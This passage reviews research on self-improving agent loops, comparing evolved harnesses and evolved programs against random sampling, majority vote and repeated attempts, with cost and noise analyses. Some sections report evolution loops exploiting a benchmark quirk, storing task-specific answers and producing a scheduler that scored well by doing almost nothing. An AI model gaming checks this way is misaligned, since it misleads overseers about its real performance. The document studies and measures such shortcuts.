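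The result agrees with the grid of seven editors but is too imprecise to add much. The 33.3% score has a standard error of 9.2 points, while the three editors are only 2.3 points apart. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks still leaves an error of about 7.5 points. If Sonnet's edits were 10 points better, which is two-thirds of the whole gain, a test of this size would miss the difference about three times in four. The other two scores also don't match any whole number of successes out of 54, so the number of attempts apparently differed between editors.

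Go was also an undemanding test of the editor. It had the smallest gain of the seven languages in which DeepSeek improved, and the ten general guidelines worked as well there as the harness evolved for Go, so an editor needed only to write down a few standard rules. A strong editor would have had more chance to stand out in Java or TypeScript, where specific knowledge mattered more.

All three editors used the same human-written diagnostic scheme. One of its failure classes applies when the solver has touched a test file and none of the grader's tests ran. The people who defined that class had already worked out what goes wrong, and the scheme also recommends a remedy, a rule about boundaries or checking in the prompt or a hook. With that much help, it's not surprising that a 20-billion-parameter model could do the rest.

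The swap therefore provides some evidence that the gain did not come from a stronger editor, but no evidence against human design as the source. Yang and colleagues credit the diagnostic scheme, although they never ran the loop without it. The obvious next experiment would keep the editor fixed and give it only the transcripts and scores, without the failure classes or recommended remedies.

### A planted fact that the loop did not learn

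The rule about test files is common knowledge among people who build coding agents. To test whether the loop could learn something that wasn't common knowledge, Yang and colleagues added an artificial obstacle to the environment. Running the failing test produced an error message containing a specific remedy, which the grader also required. General habits such as keeping changes small or running the tests could not overcome the obstacle. The useful edit was to record the remedy in the harness so that later attempts would start with it.

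The loop wrote its usual general advice about checking one's work instead. Held-out scores fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in the control condition, and from 76.1% to 71.7% when the environment made the error text more visible. The researchers conclude that the loop is good at recall, meaning it recognises a familiar kind of failure and applies a known remedy, but that they have no evidence that it discovers new facts about an environment.

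However, the experiment gave the loop little reason to record the fact. The seed already succeeded in more than three-quarters of its attempts, even though the grader enforced the obstacle, so it must usually have read the error message and dealt with the problem on the spot. A note in memory could then save some steps but hardly raise the score. The drops are also small, since the percentages are consistent with 46 attempts per score, and the drops would then be one and two attempts.

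The harness's design may also have discouraged the right edit. Its memory rejects any lesson that contains a task's name or a repository path, because the designers wanted lessons that apply everywhere. This filter could have rejected a fix that depended on a particular file.

### Recall and discovery in other systems

Other experiments suggest that loops can record new facts but often struggle to generalise from them. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 240 office tasks around invented company rules that no model could know in advance, such as how long an invoice stays valid at one firm. In each of 24 groups, agents studied five tasks, wrote what they had learned into a skill file, and then attempted five new tasks that combined the same rules differently.

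All four agents improved with every kind of feedback. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising 16.4 points from 50.6%. A model given all the rules scored 91.6%, so the agent closed about 40% of the gap. These results show that current agents can learn facts that are not already in the model. But the biggest gains came with a lot of outside help, when the agents saw the correct answers to the practice tasks. The benchmark also included only groups of tasks in which this kind of practice had raised a test agent's score by 10 to 30 points, so some improvement was to be expected.

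Human instructions on how to learn made little difference in *GDPevo*. A one-sentence request to summarise experience worked at least as well as four ready-made procedures for writing skills. With GPT-5.5, the request produced a gain of 15.5 points, compared with 11.1 to 13.0 for the procedures. This suggests that an elaborate procedure may not always be necessary. The loop of Yang and colleagues may still need its failure classes, though, because its editors had to work out what went wrong, whereas the *GDPevo* agents could compare their reasoning with the right answers.

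*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates recording a fact from inferring the rule behind it. In one task, the agent learns that flights in "review queue B8" do not count, and that Lufthansa belongs to the queue. Feedback on practice attempts shows that Thai Airways also belongs and ITA Airways does not. The hidden rule is that B8 contains the founding members of Star Alliance. The test includes other founding members, such as United Airlines, that never appeared in the feedback.

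With GPT-6-Luna, the best of six learning methods scored only 5 points above an agent that never updated its notes. For the three methods that gained at all, the notes contained the group member from the feedback in 75% to 98% of cases, but almost never named the group that members such as Lufthansa and Thai Airways had in common. The agents had stored a specific new fact, which the loop failed to do in the planted-fact experiment.

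When the researchers gave Luna a hint that labels stand for well-known groups, the scores of those three methods rose by 14.5 to 16.5 points, roughly three times the best gain from feedback alone. Luna could already identify the members of these groups, and it could use the evidence once it had the hint about what kind of rule to look for. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the methods reached 78% without the hint, and the hint added only 3.0 and 5.5 points.

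The Star Alliance task lies somewhere between recall and discovery, because the model can recall the answer but has to connect it to the task. The rule about test files is similar. Haiku could presumably have stated it when asked, yet the seed kept breaking it until the loop read the failures. Asking a model for its knowledge is not always enough. *SkillsBench* found that agents did worse with skills they had written before attempting any tasks. Even a loop that only recalls known remedies may therefore gain from experience, because the failures indicate which remedy to apply.

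A better planted-fact experiment would make the fact impossible to learn within a single attempt, for instance by revealing it only in the feedback afterwards. The seed would then fail consistently, and recording the fact would clearly help. Checking the harness text as well as the score would show whether the editor failed to record the fact or the solver failed to use it.

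## Random sampling and majority vote against evolved programs

If a loop mainly helps a model recall what it already knows, asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer might work about as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using systems that evolve programs: a model edits them, a checker scores them, and the system builds on the ones that score well. In mathematics and in machine learning competitions, the better of two simple baselines did about as well as the evolutionary system on the same budget. In agent design, a hand-written majority vote beat every harness that the ordinary searches selected. Later experiments suggest that building on the best program so far helps on some tasks, but that more elaborate methods rarely add much.

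Most of these experiments evolve a program that is a solution to a mathematical problem, rather than the harness of the agent that writes it. They are still relevant to self-improving agents because the loop is the same.

### Two baselines without selection of parents

In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time and never sees an earlier attempt. The experimenters run all the programs and keep the one with the best score. They drew 2,000 programs for each mathematical problem.

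Sequential conditioned sampling starts the same way, with 20 programs. For each program in the next generation, it picks three at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors, and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten generations it restarts from scratch. Six of these trials give 1,200 programs.

Unlike evolutionary systems such as the DGM, neither baseline favours high-scoring parents. Both use the same model, problem statement and checker as the evolutionary system, and both still choose the highest-scoring program at the end. If a baseline matches an evolved program, selecting good parents was not necessary for that result. The model's knowledge, the human work of setting up the problem and the number of attempts are enough to explain it.

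Conditioned sampling still provides some feedback, because the model can read the scores of the three programs and imitate the best one. Only independent sampling removes both the inheritance and the feedback.

### Mathematical bounds and machine learning competitions

The nine mathematical problems come from work on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed-source system for evolving programs. One is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program outputs the positions and radii, and a checker confirms that the circles fit. Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with few hints.

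| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
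| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and conditioned sampling on six. Two of the matches in each count are problems on which every method reached the same bound. Leaving those out, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling by five problems to two and lost to conditioned sampling by four to three. So evolution had some advantage over plain sampling, but none over a method that showed the model a few random earlier programs. (AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.)

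These counts could easily change on a rerun because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each and found that rankings can depend on the number of runs. On a task about planning data transfers, one method ranked last by its expected score from a single run but first by its best score across 40 runs.

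*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier workshop version of the study by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, compared with four in the later version. Part of the difference may be due to changes the researchers made to some of ShinkaEvolve's settings for the later comparison, because it was not competitive with the defaults.

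The two sampling baselines were compared with AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, on ten such competitions. Each method had 24 hours per competition on the same hardware. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling in three. Independent sampling reached the median human score in only four competitions, while the other two methods each reached it in eight. Programs written in one attempt almost never ran, so in both baselines the model also used error messages to debug each program until it worked.

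### Majority vote against evolved agent harnesses

The test closest to a self-improving agent used questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each harness could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each searched for a good harness. Independent sampling evaluated 50 harnesses and ShinkaEvolve about 60, while ADAS could make up to 90 evaluations. Each search scored its candidates on three passes through the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the best. The 2025 questions served as the held-out set.

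The human-built alternative was majority vote, which samples five or ten answers to the same question from the model and returns the most common one, breaking ties at random.

All three searches selected harnesses that lost more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. Majority vote lost only about 5 points and scored higher than all of them on the held-out questions. The 2025 questions are probably harder, so the drop in majority vote is a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from selecting harnesses that scored well by chance.

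Scores are noisy enough to make the best of many harnesses look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a five-answer majority vote needs more than 60 passes through the 2025 questions before the standard deviation of its score falls to half a point. By the same scaling, three passes leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Among 50 equally good harnesses with scores this noisy, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it is.

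The researchers then re-evaluated the selected harnesses with ten passes each. Their scores on the 2024 questions fell, and ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling no longer differed clearly. A run of ShinkaEvolve's harness had an estimated 49% chance of beating a run of the harness from independent sampling.

They also changed how the search chose its winner. Every harness still got a small first test, but those that looked competitive got a larger one. The search then compared candidates by their estimated probability of beating all the others instead of by a single average. With this change, independent sampling selected a harness that still performed well on the 2025 questions and matched the ten-answer vote. They report this change only for independent sampling, so it might also have helped ShinkaEvolve or ADAS.

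Majority vote is a good expert-designed equivalent in some respects. It uses the same solver, and the ten-answer version stays within the same limit of ten calls. The searches failed to beat this simple design even though much stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the harnesses (but did not answer the questions). But the comparison does not match human effort, since majority vote was already well known and took almost no work to write. Voting also suits AIME unusually well because each answer is a single number. Voting on changes to a software project would be much harder because two correct solutions can look quite different.

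The comparison may be even worse for ADAS because its archive normally starts with majority vote. If the AIME run kept the usual starting designs, the search already had a version of the method that did best but selected one that did worse.

### Reading earlier designs, and paying for new ones

The starting designs also guided the editor better in El and colleagues' ADAS-style loop. GPT-4o wrote 30 designs in each run, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The table gives the best design's test score on each benchmark, averaged over three runs. These scores show how far to trust the conclusion about the starting designs.

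| Benchmark | Best starting design | Editor saw all designs | Editor saw only starting designs | Editor saw the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |

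Nearly three-quarters of the advantage from hiding the loop's designs comes from MGSM, where the gap is 10.6 points, about twice its standard error. On the other three benchmarks it is at most 1.6 points. This is only moderate evidence that the earlier designs did harm. A safer conclusion is that they gave the editor little useful guidance. They also made each new design more expensive, because the prompt grew with every iteration.

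El and colleagues' cost comparison can be written as a formula. Let C be the cost of designing an agent, c its cost per question and a its accuracy, with the subscript d for the designed agent and s for the starting one. The costs per correct answer are equal when

(C + n × c_d) / (n × a_d) = c_s / a_s,

which gives a break-even number of questions

n = C / (c_s × a_d/a_s − c_d).

If the denominator is zero or negative, the design never pays for itself. This happens whenever cost per question rises by at least the same percentage as accuracy. On MGSM, the editor given only the starting designs raised accuracy by 35%, but its agent did not break even at any scale, so its cost per question must have risen by roughly 35% or more.

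This calculation favours the human designs in one way, since it excludes the cost of developing them. It also leaves out the value of a correct answer. An expensive agent can be worth using when a mistake costs far more than a few extra model calls.

### Hints and search spaces that people supplied

People can also contribute through the prompt and the starting program. ShinkaEvolve's standard set-up for circle packing begins with a program that arranges the circles in rings, and its expert prompt describes the features of good and bad solutions. ShinkaEvolve reached the best bound in the comparison, 2.63598, in all three runs with both, but in only one with the same starting program and minimal hints.

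Gideoni and colleagues also tried a nearly empty starting program that placed tiny circles in fixed positions, and ShinkaEvolve reached the bound from it in all three runs without the expert prompt. The search may therefore not need expert hints, which seem to have compensated for a human-written starting point that led it astray. With three runs per setting, this evidence is suggestive at best.

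The hints did not help the baselines. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Independent sampling did better, reaching 2.63598 with 1,000 programs, when the prompt included a function that computes the largest possible radii for given circle centres.

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the expert prompt by watching the system make mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. If so, the prompt contains lessons from earlier runs, and a matched budget should include those runs. Giving every method the same prompt would still be unfair, because the advice fits one method's typical errors better than another's.

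Changing the problem's formulation had a larger effect than changing the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each can be negative only up to some distance from zero, and the task is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. In the published formulation, a program builds the function using only the first four polynomials of a family. The researchers allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors.

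With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. AlphaEvolve had improved the earlier human result only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the reformulation gained about 20 times as much. Shrinking the search space by limiting each circle's radius to 0.1 had the opposite effect, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

The searches could not have made these changes, because people fixed the checker and the form of the answer in advance. The reformulation result is only one example and doesn't show that search methods are equally good in general. When every method reaches the same limit, the problem is too easy to distinguish between them.

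### What building on the best program adds

The baselines leave out the simplest form of evolution, which is to keep editing the best program found so far. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested this approach. In each round, the method draws a batch of edits to the current best program, usually 64 or 512. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well. The method keeps no archive and doesn't try to keep the population diverse.

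Beck and colleagues object that the two sampling baselines are not consistently better than both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, and call them worse on the three problems their own paper studies. Hill Sampling found better bounds on two of these problems, reaching 2.635983 on circle packing and 0.38090 on Erdős minimum overlap, where independent sampling had reached 0.3811. But on sums and differences of sets, its best score was 1.1095, below the 1.1237 from independent sampling and 1.1178 from conditioned sampling. These comparisons across papers are also loose because Hill Sampling used smaller open models and often many more attempts, including about 36,000 completions for its Erdős result.

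Their own control is more informative because it uses the same model and the same number of completions. It repeatedly samples edits to the original program and never builds on the best one. Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and found the best Erdős bound, although repeated sampling had a high average there. The two methods did not differ significantly on the sets problem.

The human starting point may again explain that last result. The initial program searched among integers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that can run into the millions. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the initial program, added a hint about these larger numbers and used a different model. The score rose from about 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. The effect of human input varied by problem. On circle packing, removing the initial hints and code made no difference, but on the Erdős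 problem, removing the initial code made results substantially worse.

A later method from one of the baselines' own developers also supports building on good programs. Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, draw a batch of candidates x′ from the current program x and choose the next program with probability proportional to

R(x′)^β / p(x′ | x).

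Here R is the program's reward, p is the probability that the model writes it, and β controls how heavily the search weights high rewards. Dividing by p favours programs the model rarely writes, which keeps the search from returning to the same few ideas. With 5,000 programs per problem from an open model, this method beat both baselines on seven of the nine mathematical problems and tied on the other two.

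But generating 5,000 programs takes more tokens with an evolutionary method than with independent sampling, because evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for three evolutionary methods on five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. On average, one evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%.

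Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact, but in their own results, moving from equal proposals to equal tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Checking the programs had a much larger effect on one task, where an evolved scheduler appeared five times as good as sampling because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. After the researchers excluded such programs, the lead was 2%.

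A lead of a few percent can also matter. On circle packing, 4% is the difference between a sum of about 2.54 and the best known value of 2.636, while AlphaEvolve's published improvement was less than 0.1%. Sampling had nearly stopped improving at the largest budget tested, while evolution was still making progress.

Evolution can also have an advantage on small budgets. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a 2026 study of programs that manage mobile networks, each search had 64 proposals from the same model. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. The searches used the same number of proposals but not the same number of tokens, so some of evolution's advantage may come from its longer prompts.

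There is less support for adding components to the basic hill-climb. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried larger archives, diverse parents, separate populations and feedback from running the code, and none gave a significant improvement. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, giving every procedure the same number of model calls within each combination. No procedure was reliably best, and variants of the evolutionary system OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives.

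The best procedure may depend on how easy it is to find an improvement. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the same model, code editor and number of experiments on 18 machine learning tasks. A greedy hill-climber averaged an improvement of 0.192 on their normalised scale, compared with 0.193 for the best tree search. The hill-climber tended to do well where small changes often helped, and broader searches did better where improvements were rare. An agent that started greedily and switched to a broader search when it got stuck outperformed both.

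## Harness evolution against repeated attempts at the same budget

Like the program searches, a loop that evolves a harness makes many attempts at the same tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether such a loop does better than an unchanged agent given the same number of attempts. It did no better on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the evolved harness gave no average gain on new tasks. Editing the harness did help in long games. A comparison on a fixed set of tasks also leaves out a major benefit of evolution, which is that people can reuse a good harness without repeating the search.

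### What a loop's attempts would otherwise buy

Suppose a loop attempts each of 50 tasks ten times, marks every attempt with a checker, and edits the harness between rounds. The fair baseline is the original agent with ten attempts per task and the same checker.

In an invented example with 50 tasks, the original agent always solves 25, has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of another 15, and never solves the other 10. With one attempt per task, it solves 28 on average, or 56%. With ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving each uncertain task at least once (1 − 0.8^10), so it solves about 38 tasks, or 77%. If the evolved harness solves 33 tasks with one attempt each, it appears to have gained 10 points over the original agent's single-attempt score. But the original agent would have solved more of these tasks if it had been given the attempts used to evolve the harness.

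Repeated attempts only produce answers to these 50 tasks, though. On 50 new tasks, the original agent again solves 56% unless it gets another ten attempts and a checker. The evolved harness still solves about 66% of the new tasks in one attempt, without a checker, if the loop's edits are generally useful, but it loses its advantage if they only suit the old tasks. Evaluating a loop therefore requires both comparing it with repeated attempts on the same tasks and testing it on tasks that weren't used in the loop.

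### Four ways to use five attempts

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task command-line benchmark, and gave each method five attempts per task. All methods started from the same harness, which had only a shell tool. In each run, the same model solved the tasks, summarised the attempts and wrote any edits, so any gain could not come from a stronger model.

| Method | What happens between attempts | Final answer without tests | Final answer with tests |
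|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Nothing, as the attempts are independent | The attempt the model judges best | Any attempt that passes |
| Sequential refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | The last attempt | Any attempt that passes |
| Harness evolution | The editor reads summaries from all tasks and edits one shared harness | An attempt with the last harness | An attempt with the highest-scoring harness |
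| Harness scaling | The editor reads a summary of the last attempt and edits a harness for that task only | The last attempt | Any attempt that passes |

When tests are available, the last three methods also receive the pass or fail results of earlier attempts. For harness evolution, the researchers used an existing loop, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). They switched off its search for ready-made harnesses elsewhere, because that would have brought in other people's designs.

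The budget counts attempts but not the cost of editing, which favours the two editing methods, though probably only slightly. In the eight-language experiments, Yang and colleagues spent $256 on analysing runs and writing edits, compared with $3,667 on running the solver.

### How the ranking depends on feedback

Without tests, the percentages of tasks solved were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
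|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Each score is an average of two runs. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten agents eight times each on the previous version of this benchmark, and the standard deviation between runs was usually around 3 points. If scores vary by the same amount here, a difference between two methods in the table has a standard error of about 3 points for one model and 2 points for the average. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over harness evolution is therefore probably real, but harness evolution's small average loss against a single attempt could easily be due to chance.

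The next table gives the results with tests, averaged over Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Method | Final answer correct | At least one of five attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 72.9 | |
| Parallel sampling | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 84.3 | 91.8 |
| Harness evolution | 75.8 | 86.2 |
| Harness scaling | 82.6 | 89.3 |

Developers usually compare an evolved harness with the original one, and here that comparison would show a gain of 2.9 points. But the evolution loop has used test results that the original agent has not. When the original agent also gets five attempts and the tests, it solves 86.0%, about 10 points more than the evolved harness.

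This comparison gives parallel sampling an advantage, because the tests pick its answer from five attempts but do not screen the evolved harness's final answer. In the right-hand column, the tests are used in the same way for every method, and five attempts solved practically the same number of tasks with an evolving harness as with a fixed one. Wang and colleagues conclude that both editing methods trail the simple baselines on both measures, but in the right-hand column harness scaling is 3 points ahead of parallel sampling and behind only sequential refinement.

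The right-hand column is also easier to interpret. If sequential refinement and harness scaling return any attempt that passes, their two scores should be equal, but the final answers score about 7 points lower.

Parallel sampling is the best simple method without tests, but when tests are available, the agent gains more from reading its failed attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent's own judgement of its work is too noisy to guide revisions, so early mistakes can compound.

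Doubling the budget to ten attempts, which was tested only with Opus 4.6, did not help the shared harness. At least one attempt succeeded on 86.5% of tasks with harness evolution, 88.7% with parallel sampling, 93.1% with sequential refinement and 94.4% with harness scaling. So editing a harness for one task can work about as well as revising the solution, but it does not produce a harness for other tasks.

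### Whether the evolved harness helps on new tasks

For the held-out test, the researchers split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolution, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final score. Averaged over the three models, the original and evolved harnesses both scored 63.2%. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, and GPT-5.4 stayed the same.

The test is too small to support Wang and colleagues' inference of severe overfitting. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success adds about 1.5 points, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one attempt each. If scores vary as much as in *Beneath the Surface*, the average difference has an error of about 3 points, and a real gain of 5 points could have gone unnoticed. The evolved harness also gained only 2.9 points on the tasks used for evolution, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks.

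*Beneath the Surface* reports a more favourable result for the same method. AHE ran for 20 rounds with GPT-5.4, starting from two existing coding harnesses. The evolved harnesses scored about 8 and 3 points higher than the originals on 20 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, and about 4 and 5 points higher on 27 held-out tasks from a banking customer-service benchmark. These are single searches on few tasks, but all four changes are positive, and eight attempts per task make the scores more precise. Across all four evolution methods in the study, held-out scores rose in ten of 16 runs, by less than 2 points on average.

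Results elsewhere are just as mixed. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), harnesses from two earlier methods scored below the initial harness on held-out tasks in 12 of 24 comparisons. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), however, two small Qwen models gained 0.133 and 0.119 on held-out tasks, roughly matching or exceeding their gains on the development tasks. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) responds to overfitting by evolving a separate harness for each family of tasks. The best test scores on unseen puzzles from two families were 98% and 100%, but Zhou compares the evolved harnesses with the initial one, not with repeated attempts.

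### Edits that store answers

Wang and colleagues also read the edits and found that most of them recorded fixes for particular tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and got the number wrong. The editor then added the correct counting procedure and facts about the dataset's columns to the prompt, and three of the next four attempts passed. In another task, the editor added a pattern for the required code and a warning not to weaken the tests.

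These examples come from harness scaling, where each harness serves only one task, so storing the fix makes sense. The edits to the shared harness were more general. For example, they added instructions to copy fragile files before changing them and prevented the agent from finishing before the required output existed. The stored fixes therefore do not explain why the shared harness failed to help on new tasks. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a shell is enough for most tasks the models can solve, which would leave little for any harness to improve.

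Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for shortcuts more directly. They also matched a different budget, the computation that the finished harness uses on each task. If an evolved harness samples five answers and takes a vote, for instance, the original harness gets five samples too. They divide the gain into three parts:

- overfitting = score of the evolved harness − its score with the detected shortcuts disabled
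- test-time scaling = score of the original harness with matched computation − its ordinary score
- remainder = total gain − overfitting − test-time scaling

An AI agent proposes which mechanisms count as shortcuts and how to match the computation, and a person reviews both choices. In 21 settings with a significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%.

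The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The figure averages about 85% on two benchmarks, a household text game and a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and 3% across the eight settings from the other two. In 21 of the 35 mathematics questions used for search, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this claim was always the right answer, and all three evolution methods added this shortcut to the harness.

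The held-out questions contained the same shortcut. One small model with an evolved harness correctly answered all 53 questions that had this option, but only 31% of the other 71. So a high held-out score can come from a quirk that runs through the whole benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked for such quirks by changing how a software benchmark formats its tasks and tool outputs. With the new formatting, one evolved harness's gain on held-out tasks fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, although on 21 tasks that is a difference of only a few successful attempts.

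The remainder can include undetected overfitting, chance and interactions between the other two parts, so it does not prove that a harness is useful either. For two models on SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet both evolved harnesses scored below the originals on held-out tasks.

### Long games favour edits

In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared harness scaling with sequential refinement on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Players must work out the rules for themselves, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with a human. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

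In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread small symbols. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions. On average, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times, so a single edit could help at many later steps.

The budget counts only moves in the game, so thinking and running these tools don't count toward it. A comparison on five other games avoids this problem by giving both methods 12 hours, including editing time. With Opus 4.8, harness scaling averaged 54.7 and refinement averaged 48.3. With GPT-5.4, the averages were 49.8 and 45.9, though refinement won three of the ten individual comparisons across the two models. Both experiments measured scores on the games used for editing, so they don't show whether the edits would help in new games.

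### When later use pays for the search

Defenders of harness evolution can argue that a fixed-budget comparison on the same tasks counts the whole cost of the search against those tasks. In *MESH-Harness* (2026), search and testing cost $166.61 in total, of which $1.98 was for running the finished harnesses on the tests. If thousands of later tasks use the harness, the search cost per task becomes small.

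Let C be the cost of the search and c_e the cost per task of using the evolved harness. Let c_r be the cost per task of reaching the same success rate with repeated attempts under the original harness. After n tasks, evolution is cheaper if

C + n × c_e < n × c_r,

which, as long as c_e is below c_r, means that

n > C / (c_r − c_e).

On the banking tasks in *Beneath the Surface*, eight attempts with one of the original harnesses solved 54.6% of tasks at least once and cost $6.23 per task. Four attempts with the harness that AHE evolved from it solved 56.7% and cost $3.56 per task. The search cost $1,235, so it would pay for itself after 1,235 / (6.23 − 3.56), or about 460 tasks. This assumes that a checker can recognise a successful attempt and that the advantage carries over to new tasks. Most of the tasks behind these percentages were used in the search.

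The case for harness evolution is much weaker without a checker. With one attempt per task, the evolved harness raised the success rate from 27.4% to 32.9% but raised the cost from $0.78 to $0.89. By El and colleagues' formula for the cost per correct answer, the evolved harness would break even after about 28,000 tasks. Small errors in the success rates would change this figure a lot.

Some evolved harnesses also use fewer tokens per task. *HarnessX* (2026) describes an evolution loop that used 107.8 million tokens on a benchmark of research questions and saved about 83,000 tokens on each later task, so the savings would offset the tokens used after about 1,300 tasks. On a household text game, another evolved harness used about 60% more tokens per task, so its only benefit was higher accuracy. In both cases, the developers measured performance on the same tasks they had used for evolution.

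Reusing an evolved harness can recover the cost of the search only if the harness performs better on new tasks or makes them cheaper to run. If the harness evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is no better than the original on new tasks and costs as much to run, then c_r equals c_e and reuse will never recover that cost. A real gain of 5 points could recover it, and the held-out test was too small to rule out such a gain.

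## Keep-if-better loops: gains that come from noisy selection

Noisy selection, like stored answers, can produce a gain that disappears on new tasks. Most loops keep the best of several noisy scores, so they show a gain even if none of their edits has any effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in models that rewrote their own instructions. When the loops selected on 16 tasks, their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. But selection also produces real gains. When a robot-control loop accepted every edit instead of selecting among them, its success rate fell.

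### A gain from four edits that do nothing

Suppose an agent solves each task with probability p, and an editor makes K no-op edits, such as adding blank lines to the code. The loop scores the original and the K edited copies on the same n tasks and keeps the version with the highest score. All K + 1 versions are equally good, so their scores differ only by luck. The standard deviation of one score is

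σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Let κ_m be the average value of the largest of m random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.16 for five. The best of the K + 1 scores lies about κ_(K+1) × σ above the true success rate, while the original's own score is correct on average. The expected reported gain is therefore

κ_(K+1) × σ.

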